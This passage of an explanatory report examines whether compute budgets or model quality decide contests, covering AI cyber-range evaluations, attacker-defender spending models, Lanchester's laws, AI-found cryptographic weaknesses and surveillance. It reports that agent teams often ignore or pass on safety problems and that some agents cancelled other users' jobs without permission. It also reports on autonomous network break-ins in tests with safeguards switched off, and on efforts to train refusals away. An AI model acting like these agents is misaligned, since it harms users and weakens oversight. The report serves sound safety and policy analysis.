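It is hard to specify what the models should refuse, however. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may give opposite orders and each claim that the law is on their side. A model may also see too little of a plan to recognise it as illegal, like an instance that receives what looks like an ordinary tax audit. Forethought considers three rules for unclear cases and finds a danger in each:

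- **Follow the intentions of whoever wrote the rules.** This gives the authors too much power, since they may have had intentions that nobody else can find in the text.
- **Predict what an official committee would decide.** The committee could then take power itself. People would ignore a supreme court that claimed to command the army, but models trained to defer to it might not.
- **Interpret the text without outside guidance.** Someone may find a loophole that no one anticipated.

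Its most confident recommendation is to spend a lot of effort and compute testing models on strange and controversial cases before anyone relies on them.

Armies may not want weapons that can refuse orders, because a system that sometimes does so might reject a lawful order during a battle. Today's military systems follow instructions, and their human operators are responsible for obeying the law. Davidson points out in the AXRP interview that building military robots that simply obey the president might be entirely legal under current American law.

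A government that runs an open model on its own chips can also try to train the refusals away. Besides refusals, Forethought wants shared access to powerful models, several suppliers for military AI, and approval from more people for projects that use large amounts of compute. Amodei suggests that AI companies publicly promise not to let single individuals use large amounts of compute without accountability. Compute rules like these could hinder someone who needs a million instances but would hardly affect the mayor with 48.

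Even well-trained models may object less often when they work in a team. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues studied why groups of agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, where each member leaves a problem to the others, as also happens in groups of people. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on.

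This can outweigh the benefit of having more agents. Suppose one agent working alone notices and reports a dangerous instruction 80% of the time, but each member of a team of ten does so only 10% of the time. The chance that anyone reports it then falls to 65%.

Srinivasan and colleagues found that putting one agent in charge of safety reliably helped, as did having a coordinator publish safety requirements for the whole team, but group chats and mutual criticism did not. Both measures that helped use very little compute, but they work only if whoever sets up the team wants the agents to raise objections.

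## Is cyber security decided by the better model or the larger budget?

The cost of skilled labour has given most small companies some protection from cyber attacks. Breaking into a company's network can take days or weeks of expert work, and few criminals would spend that long on a small target. AI models can now break into simulated company networks without human help, sometimes for less than $200. Better models succeed more often, and so do models given more tokens, so cyber security is a good test of how far a larger budget can make up for a weaker model.

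### Break-ins to simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds artificial company networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. Attacking it involves 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's results kept improving up to that limit.

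In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

Open-weight models did worse, but they weren't far behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, found that the best ones matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average. The most capable US models reached step 28.5 on average, and the best two had finished in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

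The Last Ones is an easy target because the attacker starts with access to the network, the designers planted a route through it, and nobody defends it. AISI therefore spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run. The times and costs come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

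| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Several of the test conditions helped the models:

- AISI switched off the models' safeguards against helping with cyber attacks.
- The network had automated protection, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them.
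- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.
- One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked recent software updates.

The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because a larger budget, better tools or a human guide might improve them. The results don't show whether the models could get past a security team actively defending the network.

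### How far can more tokens replace a better model?

In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Drew Breunig put the cost of each Mythos Preview attempt in April at $12,500, based on 100 million tokens at Anthropic's output price of $125 per million. But an agent on a long task mostly rereads its earlier work, which is much cheaper than writing. AISI later estimated that a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85. Mythos Preview's prices were five times as high, so a similar run would have cost about $425.

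In April, three in ten attempts succeeded at $425 per attempt, or about $1,400 per success. In December, GPT-6.2 Astra's typical success cost $168, about an eighth as much, on a harder network. Most of the difference came from using fewer tokens. Tokens per success fell from up to 333 million to about 73 million, a factor of 4.6, while the average price per million tokens fell from about $4.25 to $2.30, a factor of 1.8.

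This comparison is rough because the models come from different companies and the networks differ. But the results on Zero Energy alone also suggest that the model mattered more than the budget. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, but by November a newer model from the same company needed only $168. AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

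In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, found a similar jump on real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 17% of Irregular's hard challenges and GPT-6 Astra on 39%, though neither solved any in the top tier.

More tokens raise the success rate, but each equal gain takes more tokens than the last. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Suppose a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That 25-point gain took 25 times as many tokens, so if the pattern held, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. Runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, so a 1.25-billion-token run would cost about $250 at the same rate, which many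 attackers could still afford.

A single attempt can also go on too long. AISI and Irregular measured the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It first fell as the token budget per attempt grew, then rose again, because the extra tokens went to attempts in which the model had already made a fatal mistake or couldn't solve the problem at all. Past that point, starting a new attempt is cheaper than continuing the old one.

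Better models also gain more from a larger budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased this length from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for one recent model, and from 2 hours to 14 for the best models. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so someone with an excellent model and a very small budget would have failed too.

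MIRI roughly estimates that, for AI tasks in general, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference to match the original. This works only until the smaller model's performance stops improving. Larger models gain more from each token on long, difficult tasks, so the smaller model would probably need even more inference for a complicated break-in.

Extra runs might be enough for Kimi K3 to match the best closed models on one test, but they might not be on another. If K3 has a 10% chance of finishing The Last Ones on each attempt, the search formula gives it about a 69% chance of finishing at least once in 11 attempts, roughly the best closed model's success rate on a single attempt. The 10% comes from one success in ten attempts, so the true rate could be below 1% or above 40%. UK AISI and CAISI also tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs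 web pages' code in Chrome. The most capable models achieved the most severe outcome, running the attacker's own code, on 20 of the flaws on average. K3 achieved it on none, so running it eleven times as often may not help at all.

### Must defenders outspend attackers?

Breunig concluded from the April results that security now depends on spending. The models given 100 million tokens were all still improving, so he argued that a defender must use more tokens looking for flaws than attackers will. "You don't get points for being clever," he wrote. "You win by paying more." He compared this to proof of work, the system in which Bitcoin's computers compete by doing vast numbers of calculations.

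He argues that cheaper tokens don't help the defender, because they help the attacker equally. How much a defender has to spend depends on what a flaw is worth to an attacker. He expects software companies to add a third stage after writing and reviewing code, in which models search for flaws until the budget is spent.

The search formula supports part of this. An attacker needs only one flaw, while the defender has to find all of them. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each run of a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding any particular one. After a defender has made D runs and fixed everything found,

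flaws left = 100 × 0.999^D

An attacker who then makes A runs finds each remaining flaw with probability 1 − 0.999^A.

| Defender's runs | Attacker's runs | Flaws left, on average | Chance the attacker finds at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 | Nearly 100% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.7 | 35% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 million | 0.005 | 0.5% |

In the first row, both sides spend the same and the attacker almost always wins. When each side does ten times as many runs, the defender almost always wins. In the last row, the attacker spends 100 times as much as the defender and gains nothing, because there are almost certainly no flaws left to find. If the number of flaws is finite and a model can find them all, the defender only needs to spend enough to find them, which may be much less than the attacker can afford.

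But some real flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose the program also has 1,000 flaws, and each run has a one-in-a-million chance of finding any given one. A defender's 10,000 runs would leave about 990 of these, and an attacker's next 10,000 runs would find about ten. Finding all the hard flaws would take millions of runs, and until then Breunig's rule is roughly right.

A short period of exclusive access to a better model can be worth more to a defender than a large budget for an older one. If a new model makes those hard flaws as easy to find as the first 100 were, an attacker who gets it first would find about ten of them in ten runs. A defender who gets it first would remove nearly all of them with 10,000 runs.

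### Are the flaws running out?

Models are finding many software flaws. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands that developers didn't know about. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes a speech in which the head of the NCSC said that developers had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on most servers.

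A high number of fixes could mean that developers are clearing a finite backlog, or that there are far more flaws than anyone thought. Better evidence of a shrinking backlog would be repeated searches with the same model and budget that find fewer flaws each time. Developers could also estimate the total number of flaws with a method ecologists use to count fish. If two independent searches of a program each find 100 flaws and 50 appear in both lists, the first search found half of the flaws in the second list. This suggests that it found about half of all the flaws, so the program has about 200. The estimate covers only flaws that such searches can find, and it is too low when both searches use the same model, because they miss the same kinds of flaws.

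Even if old flaws run out, new code brings new ones. A program that rarely changes could become very safe, but a company that ships thousands of lines of AI-written code every day has to keep searching for flaws. Breunig's extra stage would give defenders an advantage because they could search the code before release, when outsiders usually have no copy to examine.

### A thousand defenders with one program

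Breunig also argues that open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, becomes more valuable when security requires spending tokens. Some programmers had suggested that companies could have AI write replacements for shared libraries (packages of ready-made code). Breunig replies that if the many companies that use a library all spend tokens on securing it, it will probably be safer than anything one of them could afford to build.

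Suppose 1,000 organisations each have $10,000, enough for 1,000 runs at $10 per run. In one case each organisation has its own program, and in the other they all use the same program and pool their runs. Every program starts with the 100 easy flaws and 1,000 hard ones described above.

| | 1,000 separate programs | One shared program |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on each program | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Easy flaws left in each | 37 | 0 |
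| Hard flaws left in each | 999 | 368 |
| Fixes to write in total | About 64,000 | About 730 |
| Attacker's average cost to find one flaw | $270 | $27,000 |

Pooling makes it about 100 times as expensive to break into any one organisation. It also saves a lot of work, because programmers write each fix once and everyone can copy it. Almost all the flaws left in the shared program are hard ones.

Pooling has a serious drawback with the hard flaws, because a single flaw in the shared program works against everybody. An attacker who wants to break into all 1,000 organisations would spend about $270,000 on the separate programs but only $27,000 on the shared one. Breunig acknowledges that a widely used package is a more valuable target, so attackers will spend more on it. The defenders' best protection is then to respond quickly. Once one victim notices the attack, the maintainers can write a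 fix for all the others, but it helps only those who install it.

Cheaper compute favours the pooled defenders in this example. If a run cost $1 instead of $10, their $10 million would buy 10 million runs and leave a 96% chance that the program had no flaws left. Even an attacker with unlimited money would then usually find nothing. Breunig's argument that cheaper tokens give neither side an advantage therefore fails once defenders can afford to find every flaw.

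The example assumes that everyone pays, but each organisation would rather let the other 999 do so, since its own $10,000 adds only 0.1% to the search. Many shared libraries also depend on a few volunteers, who have to check that each reported flaw is real and that the fix doesn't break anything. A thousand organisations sending AI-written reports to one volunteer could easily slow the work. In that case, funding maintainers may do more good than another million runs.

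AI companies have tried to give defenders of important software a head start. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, which it later extended to about 150 more in over fifteen countries. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newer Mythos 5.2 is available to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists at the same prices as Fable 5.2, which are less than a third of Mythos Preview's. OpenAI has a similar programme. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind, these defenders have roughly that long before anyone can download a comparable model without the safeguards.

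### When somebody is watching the network

The calculations so far let an attacker try again indefinitely. On a real network, a failed attempt may alert the defender. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and gets the attacker caught with probability d, and that an attacker who is caught can't try that target again. Then

chance of ever succeeding = p ÷ (p + d)

When attackers can be caught, extra attempts can't always make up for a weaker model. If each attempt has a 30% chance of being detected, and detection ends the attack, a model that succeeds on 10% of attempts gets in only 25% of the time, even with unlimited attempts. A model that succeeds on 70% gets in 70% of the time. Without detection, 11 attempts with the weaker model would be about as good as one with the stronger model.

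Monitoring therefore makes model quality matter more for an attacker who needs one particular target. It is less effective against a criminal who will rob anyone, because the criminal can make up for a weaker model by trying more companies. By the same numbers, a criminal gets into 700 companies by trying 2,800 with the weaker model or 1,000 with the stronger one.

These percentages are invented, and nobody knows how often current models would get caught. AISI's tests gave the models no reason to avoid detection. A model that has to hide may work more slowly and succeed less often, or it may be good at hiding.

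Defenders can also use AI to watch for intruders, but Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that attackers can use AI more freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if an agent crashes somebody else's server. A hospital that lets an agent disconnect suspicious machines could lose access to patient records in the middle of an operation, so it will probably want a person to approve such decisions, which takes time.

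### What does a small organisation gain from access alone?

A small company mostly needs to avoid well-known mistakes, such as missing updates, weak passwords and services needlessly open to the internet. It doesn't have to find new flaws in Windows. A model can read the company's settings, list the problems and explain how to fix them. One or two runs find most of the problems and cost a few dollars, and more runs add little.

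Current attacks suggest that this would prevent much harm. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes an NCSC report on 24 November 2026 of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC attributed the attackers' falling costs largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to other models. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The attackers are using AI to try familiar attacks on more organisations, faster and more persistently, not to outspend anyone in a search for unknown flaws.

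Open models are cheap enough for an attacker to test many poorly protected companies. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make 71 runs with DeepSeek's model for the price of one Opus 4.6 run.

If the company writes its own software, it can also have a model look for flaws in it. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by Britain's technology department (DSIT) and the NCSC, describes weekly sessions in which staff used leading models to scan the government's public code. It cautions that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean a model can find and fix real flaws. A small company with no security specialist would have more trouble than the government's staff did in telling a real flaw from a false alarm.

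Monitoring for intruders costs more because it is continuous. If a company's computers produce 500,000 log lines a day at 40 tokens each, Haiku 5.5 could process them for about $730 a year and Fable 5.2 for $58,400. The company could afford Haiku, or a filter that sends only suspicious lines to Fable. It would still need someone on call overnight to respond to alerts.

Access to the best models is limited too. A dental practice is unlikely to qualify for a programme meant for security teams, and the safeguards on public models may block some of its questions. The practice still benefits when Microsoft or the Linux developers use those models and send out fixes. But it can't repair a supplier's closed product itself, and if the supplier no longer supports the practice's X-ray machine, there may never be a fix.

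After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised exposing less to the internet and installing fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. A large bank can have staff test and install an update overnight. The dental practice may rely on a contractor who visits once a month. If a fix came out the day after a visit, the practice would remain exposed for four weeks, whatever model it uses.

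## Can many people with the same model offset one actor who runs far more copies?

A government might run 1 million instances of a model while 10 million citizens each run one instance of the same model. Together, the citizens would have ten times as many instances, but this may not help them if the government can deal with them a few at a time. The outcome depends on the kind of contest and on how well the citizens combine their efforts.

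### Ten million instances in 10,000 groups

The ratio formula for contests, in which the exponent m sets how strongly relative spending counts, comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. He introduced it in 1980 to study rent-seeking, in which people and companies spend money to win favours from the state. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, gives a version for any number of contestants:

chance that contestant i wins = eᵢ^m ÷ (e₁^m + e₂^m + … + eₙ^m)

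Divide the 10 million citizens into 10,000 groups of 1,000, and count any group's victory as a victory for the citizens.

| m | Government's chance against 10,000 separate groups | Government's chance against all 10 million united |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 24% |
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 99% | 1% |

When m is 1, it makes no difference whether the citizens unite. When m is 2, they almost always win if they unite and almost always lose if they don't. When m is 0.5, they do better if they stay separate, because the first few instances in each group achieve the most.

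Nobody has measured m for contests between AI systems. It is probably low when many independent attempts help, as when thousands of journalists follow different leads, and high when the largest effort makes the others ineffective. The formula also assumes that a third contestant never changes the relative chances of the other two, which Corchón considers debatable. In his example, one team wins a sports league half the time when three teams play, but always wins when one of its rivals stays out.

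Contestants also choose how much to spend, and one with little at stake may spend nothing. In an example from Hirshleifer, a prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, and the odds depend on the difference in their spending. The first side spends about 66, and the second spends nothing and keeps a 7% chance of winning. Under Tullock's formula with m = 1, their best choices would be 64 and 16, and the second side would win 20% of the time. The landlord with 50,000 former tenants is like the first side, because a ruling that covers every deposit is worth far more to the landlord than one deposit is to any tenant. A tenant may therefore sensibly give up even with an equally good model.

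### Lanchester's two laws

A better-known account of why it matters whether the smaller groups unite comes from the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, who during the First World War published two simple models of how armies wear each other down.

The linear law describes hand-to-hand combat in which each soldier faces one enemy at a time. If the soldiers are equally skilled, each side loses one soldier for every one it kills. The winner's survivors then equal the difference between the armies' starting sizes, and neither army gains anything by keeping its soldiers together.

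The square law describes soldiers with guns, who can all fire at the same enemy. Each side then loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. If A and B are the sizes of the two armies, and α and β are how many enemies each of their soldiers can put out of action per hour,

rate of change of A = −β × B

rate of change of B = −α × A

It follows that αA² − βB² stays constant throughout the battle. If the soldiers on both sides are equally good, the larger army wins with √(A² − B²) survivors. *The air strategist as business guru* (2006) gives the example of an army of 500, which is evenly matched with another army of 500 but comfortably defeats two separate armies of 250. By the formula, 433 of the 500 survive the first battle and 354 survive the second.

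The next table applies both laws to the government's 1 million instances. The separate groups fight one after another.

| Opponent | Linear law | Square law |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 separate groups of 1,000 | The government loses everything after defeating 1,000 groups | The government wins and keeps 994,987 instances |
| 10 million united | The citizens win and keep 9 million | The citizens win and keep 9,949,874 |

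Under the square law, if the government fights the 10 million citizens one group at a time, it defeats them all and loses only 0.5% of its instances. If the citizens fight together, the government loses all its instances and the citizens lose 0.5% of theirs.

The square law also makes quality a poor substitute for numbers. An army a tenth the size of its opponent needs soldiers 100 times as effective to fight it to a draw. If everyone has the same model, neither side has an advantage in quality.

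Real battles often fit neither law. Some military analysts use an exponent of 1.5 instead of 2, which would leave the government with about 776,000 instances after defeating the separate groups. With an exponent below about 1.33, the government would lose to them. Horwood, MacKay and Price tested the square law against data from several air campaigns and found that air combat doesn't follow it. Numbers affected attackers and defenders differently, which Lanchester's equations don't allow for.

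### How copies of a model differ from soldiers

The square law works because dead soldiers stop shooting, so an army that falls behind gets weaker and falls further behind. But when an AI instance loses an argument, its owner has spent some tokens and can start another instance in seconds. The owner can still run out of money or willingness to continue. A tenant who has used up a $20 budget drops out of the dispute, as a casualty drops out of a battle, but the landlord doesn't cause that loss merely by running more instances.

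Soldiers with guns can all aim at one enemy, but a million instances often can't all work usefully against one opponent. A court limits the length of a filing, and a judge has limited time to read. A voter can have only one conversation at a time. These contests fit the linear law better, or they resemble a task where more runs add little value after the first few.

Still, one part of the analogy applies widely. A large actor benefits when it can concentrate on one small opponent at a time. Suppose the landlord has $80,000 to spend on compute. Spread over 50,000 disputes, that is $1.60 each, which any tenant can match. But if one ruling would settle all the cases, the landlord can spend the whole $80,000 against a single tenant. Under Tullock's formula with m = 1, a tenant who spends $1.60 would have a 0.002% chance of winning. If all 50,000 tenants pool their $1.60, they also have $80,000,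 and their chance is even. Courts in some countries let people combine their claims for this reason, although the facts and the law usually matter more than spending.

### What happens when both sides invest more?

Cheaper compute lets both sides do more, which can change who has the advantage even if their relative resources stay the same. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that in both invasions and the search for software flaws, growing investment first helps the attacker and later helps the defender.

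Their model of software flaws counts zero-days, meaning flaws an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. A program has N flaws. The attacker's effort A and the defender's effort D are measured by how many flaws each would find, and each side finds a random set. The expected number of zero-days is then

the smaller of N and A × (N − the smaller of N and D) ÷ N

The first part is how many flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of flaws the defender has missed. With 100 flaws:

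| Defender's effort | Zero-days if the attacker's effort is equal | Zero-days if it is ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

At first, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more effort gives the attacker more zero-days. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, few remain for the attacker, even with a much larger budget.

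Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together produce this pattern:

- A defender who fully covers one point of attack stops nearly every attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- With less investment, the attacker can find points that the defender has covered poorly.
- An attack succeeds overall if it succeeds at one point, and fails if it fails at all of them.

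France's Maginot Line illustrates the second and third conditions. The fortifications covered part of the eastern border but not the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 Germany went around them. If France and Germany had both spent twice as much, France might have been able to defend the whole border.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of destroying its target and the ship fires two at every incoming missile, one missile in 100 gets through. The ship will probably survive an attack of 10 missiles, but if the attacker fires 1,000 and the ship fires 2,000 interceptors, about ten get through. Under these assumptions, more investment on both sides always helps the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that swarms of defensive drones might eventually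 cover every approach to a target, but they are far from certain.

The same test helps explain why citizens have trouble defending themselves against surveillance. People can protect their own phones, but not the records that banks, phone companies and friends hold about them. Those gaps remain however much people spend, so the contest may never reach the stage at which the defender gains.

Garfinkel and Dafoe found that software defenders gain when they and attackers tend to find the same flaws. Publishing an AI model could have this effect, because an attacker who searches with the same model as the defender will mostly find flaws that the defender has already fixed. But their basic mathematical model assumes that no new flaws appear during the search. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that the result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. A company that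 never installs updates stays in the first row of the table while its attackers move to lower rows.

Some technologies may favour attackers however much defenders invest. Pilz and colleagues give the example that even a very capable model for predicting how proteins behave may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. According to a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity, and AI may increase it. In such cases, a million more instances working on defence might make little difference.

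### When do numbers stop mattering?

Running more copies of a model gives no advantage once extra runs stop improving the result. If three readings of a lease find as much as a million would, a landlord who can run a million has no advantage over a tenant who can run three.

The number of copies each side runs also matters less when one discovery serves everyone. If one group of citizens finds a flaw in a messaging app and the developer fixes it, every user gets the fix. If another group works out how to challenge an unlawful fine, it can publish a template. Other groups don't have to repeat the work, so they can use their copies for something else. Organisations gain the same advantage when they pool the defence of shared software.

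The clearest case is a defence that takes far less work than the attack, such as encryption. Encryption scrambles a message with a secret key, which is a string of bits (0s and 1s). An attacker who knows no better method has to try keys until one works (a brute-force attack). A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work.

AES, the most widely used standard for this kind of encryption, has keys of at least 128 bits. Give an attacker a billion machines that each try a trillion keys a second:

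- Number of keys: 2¹²⁸ = about 3.4 × 10³⁸
- Keys tried per second: 10⁹ × 10¹² = 10²¹
- Average time to find the right one: 1.7 × 10¹⁷ seconds, or more than 5 billion years

A billion machines can brute-force an encryption key a billion times faster than one machine can, but adding 30 bits to the key cancels that gain, because 2³⁰ is about a billion. Doubling an AES key from 128 to 256 bits raises the number of scrambling rounds from 10 to 14, which is about 40% more work for the user, and multiplies the brute-force attacker's work by 2¹²⁸. A person with a cheap phone can therefore protect a message against all the data centres on Earth, as long as brute force is the only attack.

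Layered defences can have a similar effect. If each layer independently stops 90% of attacks, the defender needs only one more layer to offset ten times as many attempts. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) similarly describes how a small change in the relative speed of attack and defence has the same effect as an exponential change in the number of attacks, but a linear increase in the number of defences makes up for it. Defenders can also slow everyone down. For example, a bank can limit how quickly money leaves an account, or lock the account after five wrong passwords, whether one instance is guessing or a million.

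Encryption hides the contents of a message, but usually not who sent it to whom. A government can also hack the phone on which somebody reads the message, or order a company to hand over an unencrypted copy. Because these routes exist, an actor with a million instances would probably use few of them to guess keys.

### New mathematics can do what more copies can't

A better method of attack can remove the protection that long keys give. If someone discovered a shortcut that reduced the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, it would speed up the attack as much as having 18 billion billion times as many machines. A single machine running a trillion steps a second could then finish in about seven months.

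AI has begun to find such methods. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to develop two improved attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds than the real one. Neither affected any system in use.

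Results like these can be hard to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a commentary on a cryptography blog, points out that anyone can test the HAWK attack by running its code, which takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, and seeing whether it recovers keys. But no one can run an attack on AES that reduces the work needed and still leaves it infeasible. A computer can check a proof that the attack works, but an expert still has to make sure the proof is about the right claim.

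In a more serious joint announcement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that each had independently found flaws in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The flaws don't affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics, and the companies say the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

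The statement names no algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods, so the public can't tell how many instances the search took. A large search may well have helped, but the result is knowledge that can be written down, and whoever has it doesn't need to repeat the search. The companies' advantage therefore came from being the first to have a model good enough to find the weakness. An open model that trails the best closed ones by several months wouldn't have given the public an equal chance to find it.

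The repair, on the other hand, serves everyone, because the new standards are public. A small company can use the same ones as a bank once its software suppliers adopt them. But the new standards can't protect messages that somebody has already copied and stored. If the old encryption on those messages becomes breakable, an agency with a large archive could read them years later, and it would need large-scale compute to read them all.

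Secrecy may not last long either. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third could too. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves point out that labs outside the United States are doing this research too.

### Can citizens watch a government as well as it watches them?

Dwarkesh Patel, who estimated the cost of watching every camera in America, doubts that citizens can use AI to check a government as effectively as the government can use it to monitor and control them. He says AI gives everyone "more leverage on whatever assets and authority they currently have". A government already has police, courts and prisons. If AI makes both sides ten times as effective, the government's advantage stays the same under the ratio formula and grows under Hirshleifer's difference formula.

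Patel thinks spreading the models more widely doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse. When only three companies have models good enough for mass surveillance, the government needs at least one of them to agree. He expects open models to catch up within about a year or two. The government could then ignore any company that refuses and run an open model, since taking notes on a camera feed doesn't require the best one available. Publishing weights gives citizens a useful tool, but it also removes one of the few chances anyone has to refuse the government.

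This argument is strongest for surveillance, where each additional person watched adds value and the government has data that citizens lack. It is weaker for uncovering abuse, because a government must keep an unlawful programme secret from everyone for as long as it runs, while critics need to expose it only once. Edward Snowden did not need to match the NSA's computing power to reveal its phone records programme in 2013, and within two years Congress had passed a law to end the bulk collection.

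AI could help find such cases in public records. Suppose 10,000 volunteers spend $10 each, which in total is enough for Fable 5.2 to read about 28,000 files of 200 pages each. If one file in 5,000 contains clear evidence of wrongdoing and the model recognises it, the search formula gives the volunteers a 99.6% chance of finding at least one.

The public's combined compute is also large. If 100 million people each pay $20 a month for AI services, they spend $24 billion a year, not far below Patel's figure of about $30 billion for watching every camera. Most of the public's spending goes to work, school and entertainment, but 1% of it, $240 million, would pay for reading about 67 million long files.

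The citizens would therefore probably have enough compute. But the files that would show the worst abuses are usually secret, and a model can't read what the government doesn't release. Snowden could reveal the programme because he worked inside it, and a government that replaces its analysts with AI will have fewer people like him. Someone also has to act on what the citizens find, so exposure works much better where courts, voters or legislators can punish the people responsible.

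Patel puts some hope in a widely shared expectation that governments don't do this, in laws against specific abuses, and in models with their own sense of right and wrong, though he doesn't claim to have a solution. His historical example is the East German border guards who didn't shoot at the crowds on the night the Berlin Wall fell.

### Why ten million agents may not act as one side

Citizens do far better united than divided in several of these calculations, but having the same model isn't enough to unite them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each person had their own agent with a single agent that served everybody, across 77 scenarios. The agents in each team depended on a limited resource and could message each other. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5.

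| Setting | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a token budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing test machines before a deadline | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Patients needing urgent appointments, with details spread over several calls | Patients booked in time, with anyone they displaced rebooked | 85% | 70% |

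In a fourth setting, where people placed a group food order or shared the cost of lodging, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

When teams sharing a token budget grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission. More communication didn't always help, since Opus 5 agents in the clinic did better when they couldn't message each other and relied on shared patient notes.

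A large actor can avoid some of these problems by having one coordinator assign all the work, but the problems also turned out to be fixable. When Paliskara and colleagues added a team leader with no jobs of its own and told it to put the most valuable work first, teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent. In the clinic, three plain instructions, such as not sending urgent patients elsewhere, raised the Opus 5 teams' success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. None of these fixes takes much compute, but they require every user to accept a common leader or set of rules, which may be harder to arrange among 10 million citizens than among eight researchers.

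The users in these experiments competed with each other and had no common opponent, so the results don't measure how a citizens' movement would perform. People who share a goal may cooperate more easily, but they may also leave the work to others, since each benefits from a victory whether or not they contributed.

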